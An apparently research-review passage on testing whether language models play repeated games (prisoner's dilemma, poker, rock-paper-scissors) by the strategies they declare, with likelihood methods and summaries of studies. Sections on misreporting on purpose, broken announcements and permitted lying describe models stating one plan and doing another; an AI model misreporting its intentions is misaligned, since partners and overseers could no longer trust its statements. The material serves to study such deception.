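Each answer is evidence for the rules that prescribe it over the rules that prescribe the other move. Suppose a model has declared tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) and its partner has played D, C, D. TF2T prescribes C, while the reading "in total, once" prescribes D. If the model trembles 5% of the time, it cooperates with probability 0.95 under TF2T and 0.05 under the other reading, so a single answer of C favours TF2T by 19 to 1.

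### Counting only the answers that discriminate

Two independent answers of C favour TF2T by 19 × 19, or 361 to 1. One C and one D cancel out. For any two deterministic rules A and B and a tremble probability γ,

odds of the answers under A against B = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ)ᵃ⁻ᵇ

where a is the number of answers that only A prescribes and b the number that only B prescribes. If both rules prescribe the same move, the answer multiplies the odds by 1, whatever it is. Answers on the cooperative path therefore favour neither rule. Which other answers count depends on the pair. The history DD is useless for separating TF2T from "in total, once", since both punish there, but it separates TF2T from always cooperate.

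The figure of 19 depends on the tremble rate. It would be 99 at a rate of 1% and 9 at 10%. The experimenter can estimate the rate from histories on which every candidate rule agrees, such as the cooperative rounds. But trembles may be more common after unusual histories, so it is safer to assume a somewhat higher rate.

An average over all rounds can make a wrong declaration look accurate. Suppose a model declares TFT but plays grim trigger, and its partner defects only in round 18 of a twenty-round game. Both rules prescribe C through round 18 and D in round 19. In round 20, TFT prescribes C, but the model plays D. Its moves match its declaration in 19 of 20 rounds, or 95%, but not in the only round where the two rules differ. Adding eighty rounds of cooperation at the start would raise the match to 99% without adding any evidence about which of the two rules the model follows.

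Overall move frequencies can mislead even more. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on records of rock-paper-scissors games. Given a list of possible players, the models had to name the two in the game and continue it. Some players chose at random with fixed probabilities, and others followed a rule such as copying the opponent's last move. Of 282 strategies the models got wrong, 41.8% still came within 0.02 of the right overall frequencies of rock, paper and scissors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

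The same study supports scoring by calculation instead of asking another language model which rule fits. A simple program that chose the player with the highest likelihood identified every player correctly from records of 100 to 1,000 rounds. The language models mostly became less accurate as the records grew longer.

The experimenter also has to read each move correctly. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas hold'em and compared the decision stated in their reasoning with the action they took. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of the decisions it could read from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models wrote their decision on a separate labelled line, the mismatch rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Most of the apparent inconsistency came from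 the program, which often picked up an action the model had mentioned and then rejected. Errors this frequent would far outnumber the deviations produced by a 5% tremble, so the experimenter should ask for the move on a separate line.

### Chance and the number of runs

Suppose a model defects in 10 of 20 runs after the same history. A deterministic rule prescribes either C or D there, so ten of the answers must be trembles. At a tremble rate of 5%, the probability of exactly ten is

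C(20, 10) × 0.05¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000001

or about 1 in 100 million, which practically excludes every fixed rule. A rule that defects with probability 1/2 produces ten defections about 18% of the time.

The experimenter may have chosen the probability 1/2 only after seeing the answers. A fairer comparison treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Ten defections then have a probability of 1 in 21, so the answers still favour some probabilistic rule over a fixed one by more than 4 million to 1.

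An even split may also arise because the model settles on "in a row" in half the runs and "in total" in the other half. One live game can help distinguish this from a fresh coin toss at each decision. If the partner plays D, C, D, C, D, C, D, the reading "in total, once" calls for defecting in rounds 4 and 8, while TF2T calls for cooperating throughout. A model that picks one reading per game should defect in both rounds or in neither. This is not conclusive, because a model that defected in round 4 may defect again in round 8 just to match its earlier move.

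For a probabilistic rule, the experimenter needs to know how precisely a count fixes the probability. If a model cooperates k times in n runs and p = k/n, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Pal and colleagues recorded a count of 13 in 50 for Llama 3.3 after its partner had exploited it, which gives an interval of about 16% to 40%. Declared probabilities of one in five and one in three both fall within that interval. The same proportion in 200 runs would narrow it to about 20% to 32%. Even twenty matches in twenty runs are compatible with a departure rate of up to 16%.

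One answer per history is also a weak basis for rejecting a rule. A model that follows TF2T with 5% trembles will answer at least one of the four histories D, DD, DCD and DDC incorrectly 19% of the time. If the experimenter collects five independent answers to each history and takes the majority, the chance that any of the four majority answers is wrong falls to about 0.5%.

Repeated calls with one prompt don't guarantee independent evidence. They measure how much the model's replies to that prompt vary, but they don't show how it would reply to a different wording. If a phrase in the prompt inclines the model to cooperate, it will influence every one of fifty runs. An experimenter who multiplies the odds by 19 for each run will soon get enormous odds that depend on a single choice of words.

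It is better to spread the runs over several wordings. If each wording is run m times and answers to the same wording have a correlation of ρ, N answers are equivalent to about N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Fifty answers, five from each of ten wordings, are equivalent to about 17 independent answers if the correlation is 0.5, and only 10 if it is 1.

Moves within one live game can also depend on each other. Wang points out that decisions in one poker hand share the same cards, stacks and opponents, so a statistical test that treats them as independent overstates the significance of its result. It is safer to count each game, rather than each move, as one observation.

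### Four verdicts

The table covers a hypothetical case in which the model's declaration means TF2T and the experimenter has ten independent answers to each history. The rivals are the other seven rules from the eight-rule comparison.

| Defections after D | After DD | After DCD | After DDC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | Declared rule supported |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | A rival supported: "in total, once" |
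| 0 | 10 | Not tested | Not tested | Several still possible: all four readings |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No listed rule fits |

In the top row, the declared rule accounts for the forty answers with one tremble, while the closest rival requires nine. In the row below, the rival is another reading of the model's own declaration, so the model has departed from the exact rule but may well have followed the strategy it described.

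Likelihood ratios only compare the listed rules with each other, so they can't show that none of them fits. With the answers in the bottom row, TFT, WSLS and TF2T tie for the highest likelihood, and Bayes' rule would give each a probability of about a third if all eight rules started out equally probable. But each of the three predicts the wrong move in all ten runs of one history. At a 5% tremble rate, the probability of ten trembles in ten runs is about 1 in 10 trillion. The experimenter therefore has to check separately, for each history, whether the best rule fits well enough.

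Two rules can also tie when neither fits. If the model defects five times in ten after DCD and otherwise answers as TF2T prescribes, then TF2T and "in total, once" have the same likelihood. More runs would settle a tie caused by missing evidence, but here they would only confirm that the model's answers after DCD are split.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) handles unclear records in two ways. It focuses on games in which a trained classifier gave both players' strategies a probability above 90%, and it adds labels based on explicit rules, so that one game can have several labels. Allowing several labels is sensible, but filtering by confidence has a drawback for testing declarations because it discards the games that would have received the verdict "several still possible".

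The experimenter should fix the thresholds before seeing any answers. One reasonable standard would require the answers to favor the declared rule over every rival by at least 100 to 1, counting each wording once, and no history to show more departures from the rule than trembles can explain. Two wordings that agree on a discriminating history are enough to meet the first requirement. Even when both requirements are met, the verdict covers only the rules that the test could exclude.

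### Six explanations of a mismatch

If the declared rule fails, the scores don't show why. The table lists six possible explanations and a control for each. More than one may be true.

| Explanation | Control | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot execute the rule | Give it the rule as an order and repeat the test | It makes the same errors |
| The experimenter misread the words | Score the other readings | Another reading fits |
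| The format affects the moves | Use another format | The mismatch disappears or changes |
| The model made up the rule when asked | Ask again in fresh sessions | It declares different rules |
| The model changed its mind about its partner | Ask for its plan again after the betrayal | The new plan fits the later moves |
| The model misreported on purpose | Vary what it gains from being believed | The declaration changes with the gain |

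The experimenter can judge orders, readings and formats from the model's moves alone. The controls for an invented rule, a change of mind and a deliberate misreport give only suggestive results, because they rely on further statements by the model, which may be no more accurate than the original declaration.

### Whether the model can execute the rule

The experimenter can test execution by telling the model exactly what to do. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instructed Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to play A first and then copy the other player's last move. The model behaved roughly like TFT in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It did not achieve robust cooperation with similar instructions in two richer games, one where players divided items and one where they exchanged messages before dividing coins. This control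 should therefore use the same game as the original test.

Models can also recognise a rule but fail to apply it. In one part of the rock-paper-scissors study, Wang and colleagues gave the models the true history before every move, so that earlier mistakes could not accumulate. The rules depended only on the opponent's last move. The table shows how often the models produced the right next move. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

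| Model | Cases where it had named the player correctly | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 66.7% | 52.5% |

Rules that look back two rounds, as TF2T does, were harder. DeepSeek Reasoner still usually recognised them, but it less often followed them without error. In a separate task with sequences built from three letters, models given the complete rule for choosing the next letter still sometimes failed when the choice depended on the previous eight letters. That is much more demanding than counting two betrayals, since there are 6,561 possible sequences of eight letters.

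A model may fail to follow an instruction even when the task is not too hard for it. The poker study followed each decision through several steps. The model first estimated its chance of winning and its pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that payment. It then wrote out the prompt's rule, which was to fold if the chance was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Finally, it stated a decision.

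In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly wrote out the rule, which required a raise, but then called because of the hand's "marginal strength". Among 653 errors Wang could classify, 33.4% were misapplied rules like this one. Another 37.8% came from poor estimates of the chance of winning, and the rest were borderline. For DeepSeek Reasoner, misapplied rules made up only 8.4% of the errors.

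Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% erred toward caution. If the model had simply been bad at comparing two numbers, it should have erred in both directions. Wang then told it to apply the rule mechanically, without qualifications about the quality of the hand, and misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. At least part of the problem was therefore that the model tended to override the rule.

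A test of declared strategies can borrow this comparison by giving the rule once as a plain order and once with an instruction to apply it mechanically. If the firmer wording removes the errors, the model was able to execute the rule. The one-sided errors also matter for scoring, because the tremble model assumes that slips are equally likely whichever move the rule prescribes. A model that declares a punishing strategy but tends not to punish would make nearly all its errors by cooperating when the rule prescribes defection, so the experimenter should count failures to punish separately from failures to cooperate.

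Putting the rule in the prompt may not help much by itself. When Wang gave the models a poker rule without asking them to write out the steps, Haiku agreed with the reference strategy in 54.6% of decisions, compared with 53.1% under a minimal prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's agreement was lower with the rule (49.3%) than under the minimal prompt (55.9%).

### Other readings and other formats

Scoring the other readings requires no new answers, but a model can match one of them too easily. The four readings of "cooperate unless betrayed twice" give the four possible pairs of answers to DCD and DDC. A model that cooperates after D and defects after DD will therefore match one of the readings whatever it does after DCD and DDC, provided its answers are consistent.

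The experimenter should use those answers to choose a reading and then test it on new histories. If "in total, once" fits the answers best, that reading also prescribes D after D, C, C, D and C after D, C, D, C. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) applies the same principle to models of how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. The paper fits each model to part of the data and scores it by the likelihood it gives to the rest, so a flexible model gains nothing from fitting noise.

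Changing the format can reveal preferences that have nothing to do with strategy. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested models in repeated games with two moves, A and B, and random payoffs. When A was the better reply to the opponent's likely move, Llama 3.1 70B often gave A a probability above 0.9. When B was better, it gave B a much lower probability, which varied widely. It still favoured A when the researchers listed B first. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B instead, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly showed no such bias.

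In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a preference for the letter that stands for cooperation would look like patience. The experimenter should swap the letters and, separately, the order in which the prompt lists them. The format of the payoffs is worth varying too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) states the payoffs in sentences because earlier research found fewer formatting effects with sentences than with a matrix. If the model matches its declaration in only one format, the declaration may still be useful to someone who always uses that format.

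### Rules made up on request

A model that makes up a rule when asked for one may make up a different rule next time. For example, ten fresh sessions might produce seven declarations of TFT and three of GRIM. A single declaration would then not reliably predict how the model plays the next game.

The distribution of declared strategies may still match the distribution of moves. After the partner plays D and then C, TFT prescribes C and GRIM prescribes D. If the model defects in about 30% of fresh runs after this history, the ten declarations together predicted its behaviour well. This match doesn't link any particular declaration to any particular game, because the sessions share no memory.

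Even if a model declares the same strategy ten times, that doesn't show it had a rule before anyone asked. Models are trained on many descriptions of tit-for-tat, so "tit-for-tat" may simply be the most likely answer to a question about strategy in a repeated game. The experimenter can vary the question to see whether the answer changes, but a stable answer still wouldn't show that the model already had a rule.

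### A changed view of the partner

A model's declared rule may apply only to a partner it expects to be reasonable. After a betrayal, the model may stop treating the partner as reasonable and abandon the rule. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* follows such changes sentence by sentence in the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The model played fifty games of thirty rounds against each of five partners: ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM and one that moved at random.

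The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about which kind of partner it faced and one about its next move. They used the probabilities of the possible answers to trace how its view of the partner and its choice of move developed. Its view tended to change before its choice did. In the typical trace against ALLC, the model settled on a view of the partner 40% of the way through but didn't settle on a move until 98%.

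The model had the most trouble with TFT. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong view of a TFT partner, it had held the right view earlier in the same reasoning. In one round-10 trace, it was almost certain that it faced TFT until it reconsidered one of its old defections in sentence 67. Eight sentences later, it no longer held that view and its probability of defecting was rising. Over all rounds against TFT, reasoning lowered the average probability of the best move from 0.71 to 0.35. Some of the wrong views were understandable, since the prompt showed only ten rounds and TFT looks the same as ALLD after a long run of mutual defection.

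To check for a change of mind, the experimenter can ask for the model's plan again after the betrayal, preferably in a copy of the conversation so that the question can't influence the next move. If the new plan predicts the later moves and the old one does not, a change of mind is a plausible explanation. But the betrayal is already in the conversation when the model answers, so the model may produce a plan that suits the new situation without having changed its mind.

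Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's private plans rarely predicted when it would break its public announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everybody loses unless one player pays a cost. Its private plan already contained the deviation in only 4.5% of these cases. Most deviations appeared after it had heard the other players, which suggests reaction more than planned deception.

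What a model says about its partner may also differ from the information it has. Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear formula, called a probe, to estimate an opponent's strategy from the internal activity of three open models. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the models' own statements. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random moves, but could have achieved nearly all of the rest by using the information inside it.

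The models also often failed to choose the best reply to the beliefs they stated. A model could therefore state that it still trusts its partner and defect anyway. The problem may be smaller in newer models, at least in games as simple as the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 mini nearly always earned the most it could given its stated beliefs in games with two possible moves, but it fell short in games with three.

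### Misreporting on purpose

A false declaration can benefit a player if its partner reads it. A forgiving player, for example, may gain by declaring GRIM, because the threat of endless punishment deters defection. The experimenter can collect declarations under three conditions: nobody will read them, a partner will read them but can't respond, or a partner will read them and adjust its play. If the model declares GRIM only in the third condition, where the threat could work, but forgives in all three, deliberate misreporting becomes more plausible.

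*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) works through every possible set of announcements in games with exact payoffs, so it shows both whether a model broke a promise and who benefited. Breaking an announcement need not be selfish. In the game about splitting a restaurant bill, Shi and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements 98.4% of the time, mostly by announcing an expensive order and then choosing a cheap one. All five players earned more than they would have by ordering expensively.

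Permission to lie also makes mismatches more common. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares the moves that agents announced in a sustainability game with what they did on the next turn. The two differed 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% with it. Most of the increase came from agents that announced an attack on one target and attacked another. The paper counts every mismatch as a lie, but an agent may instead have changed its plan between turns.

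Varying the gain is only a suggestive control for a similar reason. If a partner reads the declaration, the game changes, and the model may sincerely choose a different rule for it. A private plan that describes the deception would be stronger evidence, although it is still a statement by the model.

### Prediction and cause

When the model's moves match its declared rule after histories where the other candidate rules would have predicted the wrong moves, the declared rule is a reasonable guide to the model's moves after similar histories in similar prompts. A match does not show that the declaration caused the moves.

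If the experimenter removed the declaration and started a new conversation, the declaration's text can't have caused the moves, because it wasn't in the model's context. Both the declaration and the moves may come from what the model learned in training, including many accounts of TFT and its success. A model can also follow a rule that it fails to name. In the rock-paper-scissors study, the share of continuations that followed the right rule without error sometimes equalled or exceeded the share of players that the model had identified correctly.

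If the declaration stays in the prompt, the comparison with a randomly assigned rule also helps show whether the text influences the model's moves. If the moves follow the assigned rule, the text affects them. If they stay the same, they probably matched the original declaration for another reason.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also intervene on it. Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activity in the direction their probe associated with a different opponent strategy. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards those they made against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the belief about the opponent into the prompt changed the choices more but did not consistently raise the payoffs.

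*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* uses a different intervention, deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and measuring how the model's predictions for the later sentences change. In a game against ALLC, deleting an observation that the partner had cooperated in almost every round affected the sentences in which the model settled on its view of the partner. A similar experiment could delete a declared rule from the reasoning before a move. It could still miss part of what caused the move, because the researchers also found signs of concepts such as risk inside the model in rounds where its written reasoning never mentioned them.

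## What experiments on models have found

No published experiment appears to have asked language models to declare a rule and then tested them against it on constructed histories. Some researchers have given models constructed histories without asking them which rule they follow. Others have recorded the rules that models declare, but whether a defection ever put those rules to use depended on the models' partners.

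### A partner who defects once

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play ten-round games against each other and against a few scripted partners. Three of the models were from OpenAI (GPT-4 and two older ones), and the others were Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0.

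One scripted partner defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine rounds. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in the other nine. This behavior is consistent with GRIM and WSLS, but not with ALLC, TFT or TF2T. It fits WSLS because each defection earned 10 points, and WSLS repeats a winning move.

GPT-4's score against a second scripted partner, who always defected, fits GRIM but not WSLS. GPT-4 earned 45 points, the total for cooperating in one round and defecting in the other nine. WSLS would have returned to cooperation after every mutual defection and earned only 25. GRIM is therefore the only one of the five familiar cooperative rules that fits both games.

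The researchers then varied the prompt for the partner who defects once. They changed the names and order of the options and replaced points with dollars or coins. Both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds in every version except two that used coins.

Information about the partner had a much larger effect. When told that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. When told that players sometimes make mistakes, it began cooperating again after the defection. A declaration that it never forgives would therefore have matched its play under the original prompt but not under the one that mentioned mistakes.

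Akata and colleagues suggest asking models to report their strategies and correlating the reports with the models' actions. Their two scripted partners already provide much of the test. GPT-4's play against the partner who defects once would contradict a declaration of TFT, and its play against the partner who always defects would contradict a declaration of WSLS. The experiment would still need to ask GPT-4 for its rule beforehand, with the same payoffs and the same announced length of ten rounds. The length matters because permanent defection is an equilibrium choice in a game with a known end, so it need not reflect a general unwillingness to forgive.

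### Every two-round history

Suzuki and Arita (2024), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, covered all sixteen possible records of the last two rounds, whereas two scripted partners produce only a few of the possible histories. They gave a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 a sentence describing a personality, showed it one of the records and asked for its next move. They did this fifty times for each record with each of seven sentences, which ranged from selfish to cooperative.

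The model cooperated in about 10% of its answers when given the most selfish sentence and about 70% when given the most cooperative one. It tended to cooperate more when the record contained more cooperation. Its answers were more consistent with the extreme sentences than with the balanced ones.

The researchers assigned these sentences, so the results can't show whether a model describes itself correctly. The sentences are also too vague to test. For example, "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals" doesn't determine a move after any particular history.

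In the main part of the study, a simulation of evolving personalities, Suzuki and Arita took one answer from the model for each of the sixteen histories and treated the answers as a fixed rule. The sentence "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success" produced a rule that defects after six of the sixteen histories. The model's randomness setting was high, so asking again could have produced a different rule. Using one answer per history limited the computation the simulation needed, but a test of declarations would need the fifty repetitions. The model would also have to write its own rule instead of being assigned a sentence, and that rule could depend only on the last two rounds.

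### Five models, fifty answers per history

Pal and colleagues applied a similar method to newer models and gave them no personality. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used the simple prompt described earlier, which asks for L or R without an explanation. They set randomness to zero for every model except GPT-5, which they set to reason at length before answering.

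The table shows how many times in fifty each model cooperated in the opening round and after each outcome of the previous round.

| Model | Opening | Both cooperated | Only partner defected | Only model defected | Both defected | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Roughly WSLS |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
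| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between WSLS and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Roughly generous tit-for-tat |

Claude and GPT-4o match their labelled rules exactly, but the other models fit their labels less closely. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates and forgives a defection with a fixed probability, whatever its own last move was. Llama forgave 26% of the time if it had cooperated and 56% if it had defected, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Gemini cooperated 42% of the time after mutual defection, about halfway between GRIM, which never cooperates there, and WSLS, which always does. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues apply the GRIM label to a Gemini rule with the same 42% rate.

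All these differences disappeared when the models played each other. The researchers ran one game for each of the fifteen pairings, including each model with a copy of itself, and told the players that the game would last at least ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, so nobody could have told Claude from GPT-4o by reading the records.

A single accidental defection would have shown the difference between the two rules. Suppose two players follow Claude's rule from the table and one defects by accident in round 3 of a ten-round game. They then take turns defecting until the end, each finishing with 26 points instead of 30. If both follow GPT-4o's rule, the same accident leads to mutual defection in every later round, and they finish with 18 and 13 points.

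When the prompt instead announced exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 changed its play. It cooperated in the first nine rounds of every game and defected in the last.

### How easily the rules changed

The original prompt said only that the interaction would last several rounds. Pal and colleagues added a sentence giving the probability that it would end after each round. At 1%, Llama no longer cooperated after any outcome that included a defection, so its generous rule became GRIM. Claude's rule stayed the same even at 50%. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5 cooperated 27 times in 50 under the original prompt, 43 times at 1% and 9 times at 50%.

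The results for Gemini and GPT-4o are less certain because two tables in the supplement conflict. At 1%, GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection 17 times out of 50 (34%) in one table and 82% of the time in the other. In both, it sometimes returned to cooperation, which it never did under the original prompt.

Small changes to the payoffs could matter just as much. In one series of games, mutual cooperation was worth 10 points and the researchers varied how much a player gained by defecting. GPT-4o returned to cooperation after mutual defection 47 times out of 50 when the gain was 1 point, but only 5 times when it was 2 points. The instruction "Play like a pro" reduced how often Claude cooperated after exploiting its partner, from 50 times out of 50 to 5.

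In all of these cases except Gemini's, the models still cooperated at least 49 times out of 50 both on the first move and after mutual cooperation, so a game without defections would not have shown the changes.

Asking a model to declare its rule also adds text to the prompt, and that text might shift the rule, much as "Play like a pro" did. An experimenter can check this by collecting the fifty answers with and without asking for the rule.

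### What two rounds of history revealed

Pal and colleagues also showed the models the last two rounds instead of only the last one. They contradict themselves about Llama in the main text, writing in a single sentence both that it always defects if it was exploited in the last round and that it cooperates unless it was exploited twice in a row.

The counts in the supplement support the second statement, except when the partner exploited Llama in the first round. Llama cooperated 38 times in 50 after mutual cooperation followed by one exploitation, and never after two exploitations in a row. After a first-round exploitation, it cooperated in round 2 only 3 times in 50.

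TF2T would have cooperated in both cases with a single exploitation. TF2T would have defected after any two consecutive defections by the partner, but Llama always cooperated if it had itself defected in at least one of those two rounds. Apart from its reply to an opening defection, Llama's behavior is close to "cooperate unless betrayed twice" if only a defection against a cooperator counts as a betrayal.

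Chaining the two-round answers gives a forecast of how each model would reply to a scripted partner. If the partner opens with two defections, Claude cooperates in round 1 and, having been exploited, defects in round 2. The history is then exploitation followed by mutual defection, after which Claude cooperated 0 times in 50. The next table gives the forecast chance of cooperation after each of five sequences of partner moves, assuming that the model opens with cooperation and that only the last two rounds matter.

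| Model | After D | After DD | After DC | After DCD | After DDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 32% | 50% | 88% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 94% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The columns other than DC are the four histories that separate the eight rules considered earlier. On those four alone, Claude would look exactly like GRIM and Llama almost exactly like WSLS, even though both models cooperate after DC and both rules defect. A live game scripted D, C, D already includes the reply to DC, so the experimenter should score that reply too.

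Claude's forecast also differs from its one-round rule. As Forgiver, it would cooperate after DD, but with two rounds in view it never does.

Some of the two-round records could arise only if someone else supplied the model's moves. In one of them, the partner exploits the model and both players then cooperate. Claude never reaches this record in its own play because it punishes exploitation immediately. When the researchers showed it the record, it defected every time, as if it still had to punish the partner. GPT-4o cooperated 43 out of 50 times after the same record, although GRIM prescribes permanent defection. If Claude declared TFT or GPT-4o declared GRIM, the declaration would fail on this record, but that failure would be weak evidence of how either model plays when it chooses its own moves.

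To turn this study into the full test, researchers would mainly need to ask the same versions of the models, under the same prompts, which rule they intend to follow. They could then use the existing counts to check any declared rule that depends only on the last one or two rounds. If Claude declared TFT under the one-round prompt, for instance, its fifty cooperative answers after mutual defection would contradict that declaration. Testing rules that depend on the total number of betrayals would require longer records.

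### Rules declared to human partners

Anwar and Georgalos collected the declarations that these studies lack, but did not control which histories arose. Of their 234 participants, 180 played against GPT-5.2 and 54 played against each other. Each person played seven games, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. The researchers reset the AI before each game, so it had no record of earlier ones.

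In the treatment closest to a test of declared rules, 72 people could chat with the AI for up to three minutes before each game but not during it, so the AI had to state its rule in advance. The AI could still draw on the chat when choosing its moves, so the treatment gives some evidence about whether it keeps to a stated plan.

The table compares the rules that the AI stated in this treatment with the shares that the researchers estimated from its moves.

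| Rule | Stated by the AI | Estimated from its moves |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 51.3% | 47.3% |
| GRIM | 17.2% | 42.9% |
| ALLC | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Two-round punishment (T2) | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Conditional, but unclear about the punishment | 28.3% | Not a candidate |
| No identifiable rule | 1.8% | Not a candidate |

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the statements and estimates broadly agree, since both consist mostly of rules that reciprocate or punish. But the figures for GRIM are far apart. At face value, the AI punished permanently much more often than it said it would, though there are several reasons to doubt this.

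One possible explanation for the gap is how the researchers classified the statements. They wrote a codebook for human readers and turned it into a program that searches the chat for about 1,150 phrases. The program labels a statement GRIM only if the speaker says the punishment is permanent, with words such as "forever" or "from then on". If the speaker leaves the response or its length open, the program labels the statement unclear. The unclear category is large enough to account for the whole gap.

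The codebook's example of a TFT statement is "if you play B, I'll switch to B next round", where B means defection. This statement specifies when the punishment starts but not when it ends, so a GRIM player could truthfully say the same thing. Some of the 51.3% may therefore be GRIM statements that omit the duration.

The program also misses some explicit statements. The researchers tested it on 198 speakers' contributions that they had not used to develop it, and compared its labels with those two human coders had agreed on. Its labels matched 87.4% of the human labels, whereas the two coders had matched each other on 77.3% before discussing their differences. But it labeled 6 of the 18 GRIM statements as unclear. If it missed the same proportion of the AI's statements, the AI actually stated GRIM in about 26% of its contributions.

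The estimate from the moves is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 62%.

### Too few defections

The main problem is that the moves contain little evidence about which rule the AI followed. The cooperative rules on their list all prescribe the same move until a player defects, so Anwar and Georgalos report the share of rounds that came after a defection in the same game.

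| Treatment | All seven games | Last three games |
|---|---|---|
| AI partner, no chat | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| Human partner, chat before every round | 28.5% | 19.3% |
| AI partner, chat before every round | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| AI partner, chat only before the game | 15.8% | 13.1% |

The share of informative rounds was almost three times as high without chat as with chat only before the game. In the treatment without chat, the researchers attributed 90% of the AI's play to TFT and 7.5% to GRIM. This is good evidence about the AI's rule, but the AI made no declarations in that treatment. The evidence is weak where it did make them.

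Even an informative round separates TFT from GRIM only if the partner has returned to cooperating. This explains an apparent contradiction in the treatment without chat. The AI punished almost every defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about six cases in ten it kept punishing until the game ended. Anwar and Georgalos compare this to GPT-4's unforgiving play in the experiment by Akata and colleagues. But they also estimate that 40% of the people in this treatment followed ALLD, and TFT never stops punishing such a partner. The games averaged just over four rounds, so punishing until the end could mean defecting only once or twice.

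### Did the AI do what it said?

Anwar and Georgalos report that players usually acted on the rules they stated, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. Most of these figures combine human and AI speakers. The paper's appendices can be used to separate the two at least partly, and they show that most of the evidence comes from the AI.

In the treatment with chat only before the game, 268 statements were labeled TFT, about 250 of them from the AI. Speakers cooperated in the opening round after 95.9% of these statements. This is weak evidence that they were following TFT, because GRIM and ALLC also open with cooperation, and speakers in this treatment cooperated in the opening round 94.4% of the time overall.

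The researchers also compared the statements with the moves throughout the game that followed. They could do this for 253 of the TFT statements, covering 1,092 rounds, and the moves matched in 95.8% of those rounds. For GRIM, the moves matched in 91.6% of 359 rounds.

These high rates are limited evidence that players followed their declared rules, because a player who declared TFT but followed GRIM would still match in the roughly 84% of rounds that came before any defection. The 1,092 rounds contained 46 mismatches. If those games had the usual share of rounds that could test the declared rule, and all the mismatches fell in such rounds, the rule failed to predict the move in about a quarter of them.

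When people could chat before every round, the researchers checked each statement against the speaker's next move. The AI acted as stated after 390 of its 436 tit-for-tat statements (89.4%). People acted on all 7 of theirs, but 7 statements are too few for a comparison.

In 108 cases in the same treatment, a speaker threatened to punish defection and the partner had defected in the previous round. The speaker then defected in 54 of them. The paper's abstract describes this as participants carrying out their threats only about half the time, but the AI made 544 of the 558 threats in that treatment. Even if the 14 threats made by people were all among the 108 cases, the AI carried out between 43% and 57% of its threats in these cases.

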